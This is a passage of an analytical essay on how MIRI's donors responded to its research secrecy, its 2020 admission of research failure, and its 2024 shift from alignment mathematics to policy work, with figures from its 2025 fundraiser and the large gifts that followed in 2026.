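Ben Hoskin, an investment analyst who reviewed AI safety charities every year, is the best-documented case of a donor put off by secrecy. He had called MIRI basically irreplaceable a year earlier. He accepted that some safety work might have to be secret, and he didn't want researchers to publish something dangerous to win donations. But he could not see how to give money to people just because they said their work was important, when they might have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoyed having secrets, or been hiding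 something bad.

Hoskin considered a remedy in which major donors would read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI was doing this, it hadn't told him. The next year he still said he could hardly give to MIRI in good faith while it disclosed so little.

Even Hoskin had considerations besides secrecy. MIRI had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve in late 2018, and he generally doubted that charities with more than a year's reserves urgently needed more money. He also seems to have resumed donating, since MIRI lists him among its recent contributors, who must have given at least $500 since about April 2021.

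Another supporter told Hoskin that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. The few outside researchers who engaged with it mostly didn't see why it would succeed, and MIRI's openness had not changed that. The point largely holds for small donors, who had relied on trust all along. But unpublished papers couldn't impress outsiders, and publication had occasionally brought in a lot of money, as when one favourable review of *Logical Induction* helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give more.

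### The admission of December 2020

MIRI had given supporters little warning that the new research was in trouble. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) said research had "continued apace". In December 2019 MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million to keep growing, after donors had helped it double its research team in two years. That month it reported "steady progress" but admitted that the concrete results were disappointing.

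A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

In 2017, MIRI began looking for a workable alternative to the standard way of training neural networks, and that attempt failed. The failure did not affect the theorems of agent foundations, and MIRI continued that research, including new public work by Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy. Donors' response to MIRI's admission of failure is therefore only an indirect test of their support for the mathematics.

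The two programmes rested on much of the same judgement, though. Soares had written in 2018 that people who weren't excited about logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. Someone who had relied on his and Yudkowsky's sense of what was promising now had a reason to rely on it less. But because the research was private, almost nobody outside MIRI could have discovered the failure. A donor might reasonably have trusted MIRI more for reporting it.

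MIRI held no fundraiser that winter because its plans were unsettled and it had already received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others during 2020. It didn't hold another until December 2025. Donations were very low from 2022 to 2024, but this is weak evidence that donors had left, since MIRI was living on its reserves and hardly asking for money. MIRI (2024) reported that it still had enough for about two years.

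### What can the gifts of May 2021 show?

Two donors, an anonymous cryptocurrency investor and Vitalik Buterin, gave MIRI far more after it had gone private and reported a failure than they had given when it published freely. Five months after reporting the failure, MIRI received its record gift, from the investor, and its largest gift from Buterin, which together totaled about $20 million.

This shows that secrecy and failure didn't drive them away, but not whether they approved of either, because neither donor publicly explained the gift. They may have admired MIRI's honesty, thought the failed project had been worth trying, or paid little attention to MIRI's research updates. Buterin's windfall from dog-themed tokens explains the timing of his gift better than anything MIRI had done.

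In December 2020 MIRI said it was regrouping and searching for plans, and it was considering several options for its future, including an entirely new approach. A donor who knew this and gave five months later was supporting MIRI's people or purpose more than a particular piece of research.

Most of MIRI's biggest named supporters did not leave. Its contributor list names 20 people with lifetime totals above $100,000, counting the Thiel Foundation as Peter Thiel. Thirteen of them are listed as recent contributors, meaning they have given since about April 2021, after both the secrecy policy and the admission. The other seven include Thiel, who had probably stopped years earlier, and Christian Calderon, whose total is almost exactly what he gave in December 2017. The $500 threshold for being listed as recent is low, however, and some of the thirteen may have become large donors only recently.

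### The 2024 change and the 2025 appeal

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the mission changed because MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI for a very long time. In a later post, MIRI (2024) said it now ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research. Technical governance includes questions such as how one country could verify what another is doing with its computer chips.

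MIRI asked the public to fund this programme in December 2025. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. The research budget included most of its governance work, and only "a small amount" of technical alignment work remained. The appeal featured Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a draft treaty, so readers could see that their donations would not mainly fund mathematical research.

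MIRI said it didn't know how many of its past funders would support the new work. It expected to have $10 million in reserve and wanted $16 million, enough for two years, so it asked for $6 million. SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations dollar for dollar.

The appeal went badly for most of the month. Donors had given $514,853 before 25 December, which left more than $1 million of the match unclaimed. They gave another $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million, so donors had narrowly claimed the full match. The late gifts probably brought in matching money that MIRI would otherwise have lost, which is less likely for its matched appeals of 2013 and 2014.

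After counting cheques and other payments that arrived later, MIRI put the donors' total at $1,802,437. The averages below are calculated from its percentages.

| | Donors | Share of money | Amount | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 155 | 62% | $1,118,000 | $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | $685,000 | $3,500 |

The 2025 appeal raised $3.4 million including the match, which was 57% of its target and more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. Excluding the match, donors gave less than in 2017, when they gave $2.2 million on top of the poker players' match. MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices may have held back some of its usual supporters. That is plausible, since two-thirds of the money raised in the 2017 appeal was cryptocurrency, but MIRI didn't publish the share for 2025.

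It is hard to know whether 155 returning donors is a high number. The 2018 appeal alone had 348 donors, so at least 193 of them didn't give in 2025, unless some gave anonymously. Some may have stopped during those seven years for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job, having children or changing their minds about other things. To know whether the new mission drove donors away, one would need to know how many would have returned if MIRI had still been doing mathematics.

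Some donors stayed through nearly all of these changes. Edwin Evans, who had provided matching funds both before and after MIRI turned to mathematics, gave about $5,000 or more to the policy appeal. Richard Schwall and Blake Borgeson are also listed among the appeal's larger donors. Evans and Borgeson had also helped oversee the changes as board members.

In the comments on a forum copy of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one dissatisfied reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that MIRI wanted donors who were willing to fund a variety of unusual experiments, many of which would fail. The employee said that anyone who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send MIRI less.

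The reader then asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee named the book and agent foundations, many of whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee was judging the mathematics by its influence on other researchers, which doesn't show a donor whether any AI is safer. An organisation whose projects usually failed for bad reasons could also ask donors to be patient with failure. The employee conceded that past projects would do little to help an outsider judge future ones.

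### The gifts of 2026

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to reach its fundraising target, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. Together they gave seven times as much as the appeal's 350 donors combined. Neither explains their reasons in MIRI's announcement.

The anonymous donor was probably a cryptocurrency holder. MIRI lists a "different" anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2026 between Buterin and Jaan Tallinn, where a gift of $2.9 million would belong if the list is in order of size. If this is the same donor, falling prices hadn't deterred every cryptocurrency supporter. The word "different" means the investor isn't the record donor of 2021, who has made no known gift since the change of mission.

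The money from the appeal and these gifts funds a different programme, so it doesn't count as support for the mathematics, except for whatever share pays for MIRI's remaining technical work. MIRI changed what it did and still raised a great deal of money, partly from people who had paid for the earlier work.

### Who pays for agent foundations now?

MIRI itself still pays for a little technical research. When the forum user Roko asked what it was doing, a member of its communications staff replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

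The clearest records outside MIRI are SFF's. In 2025, Tallinn gave agent foundations researchers about $1.3 million, roughly three-quarters of MIRI's 2016 budget. In 2026, he and Moskovitz together gave some of the same researchers $910,000. A considerable part of this research therefore still depends on two wealthy donors.

While MIRI did the mathematics, nobody could tell from a gift whether the donor was supporting the theory or the organisation. Now donors can fund one without the other. In 2025 Tallinn gave similar amounts to the theory and to MIRI, counting the match for MIRI's appeal. Moskovitz has so far given MIRI more than twelve times what he gave those agent foundations researchers through SFF in 2026. Yet Open Philanthropy, which distributes mostly his and his wife's money, had been the largest institutional funder of MIRI's mathematics. Ordinary donors' choices are much harder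 to see, because someone who sends $500 to a former MIRI researcher usually appears on no public list.
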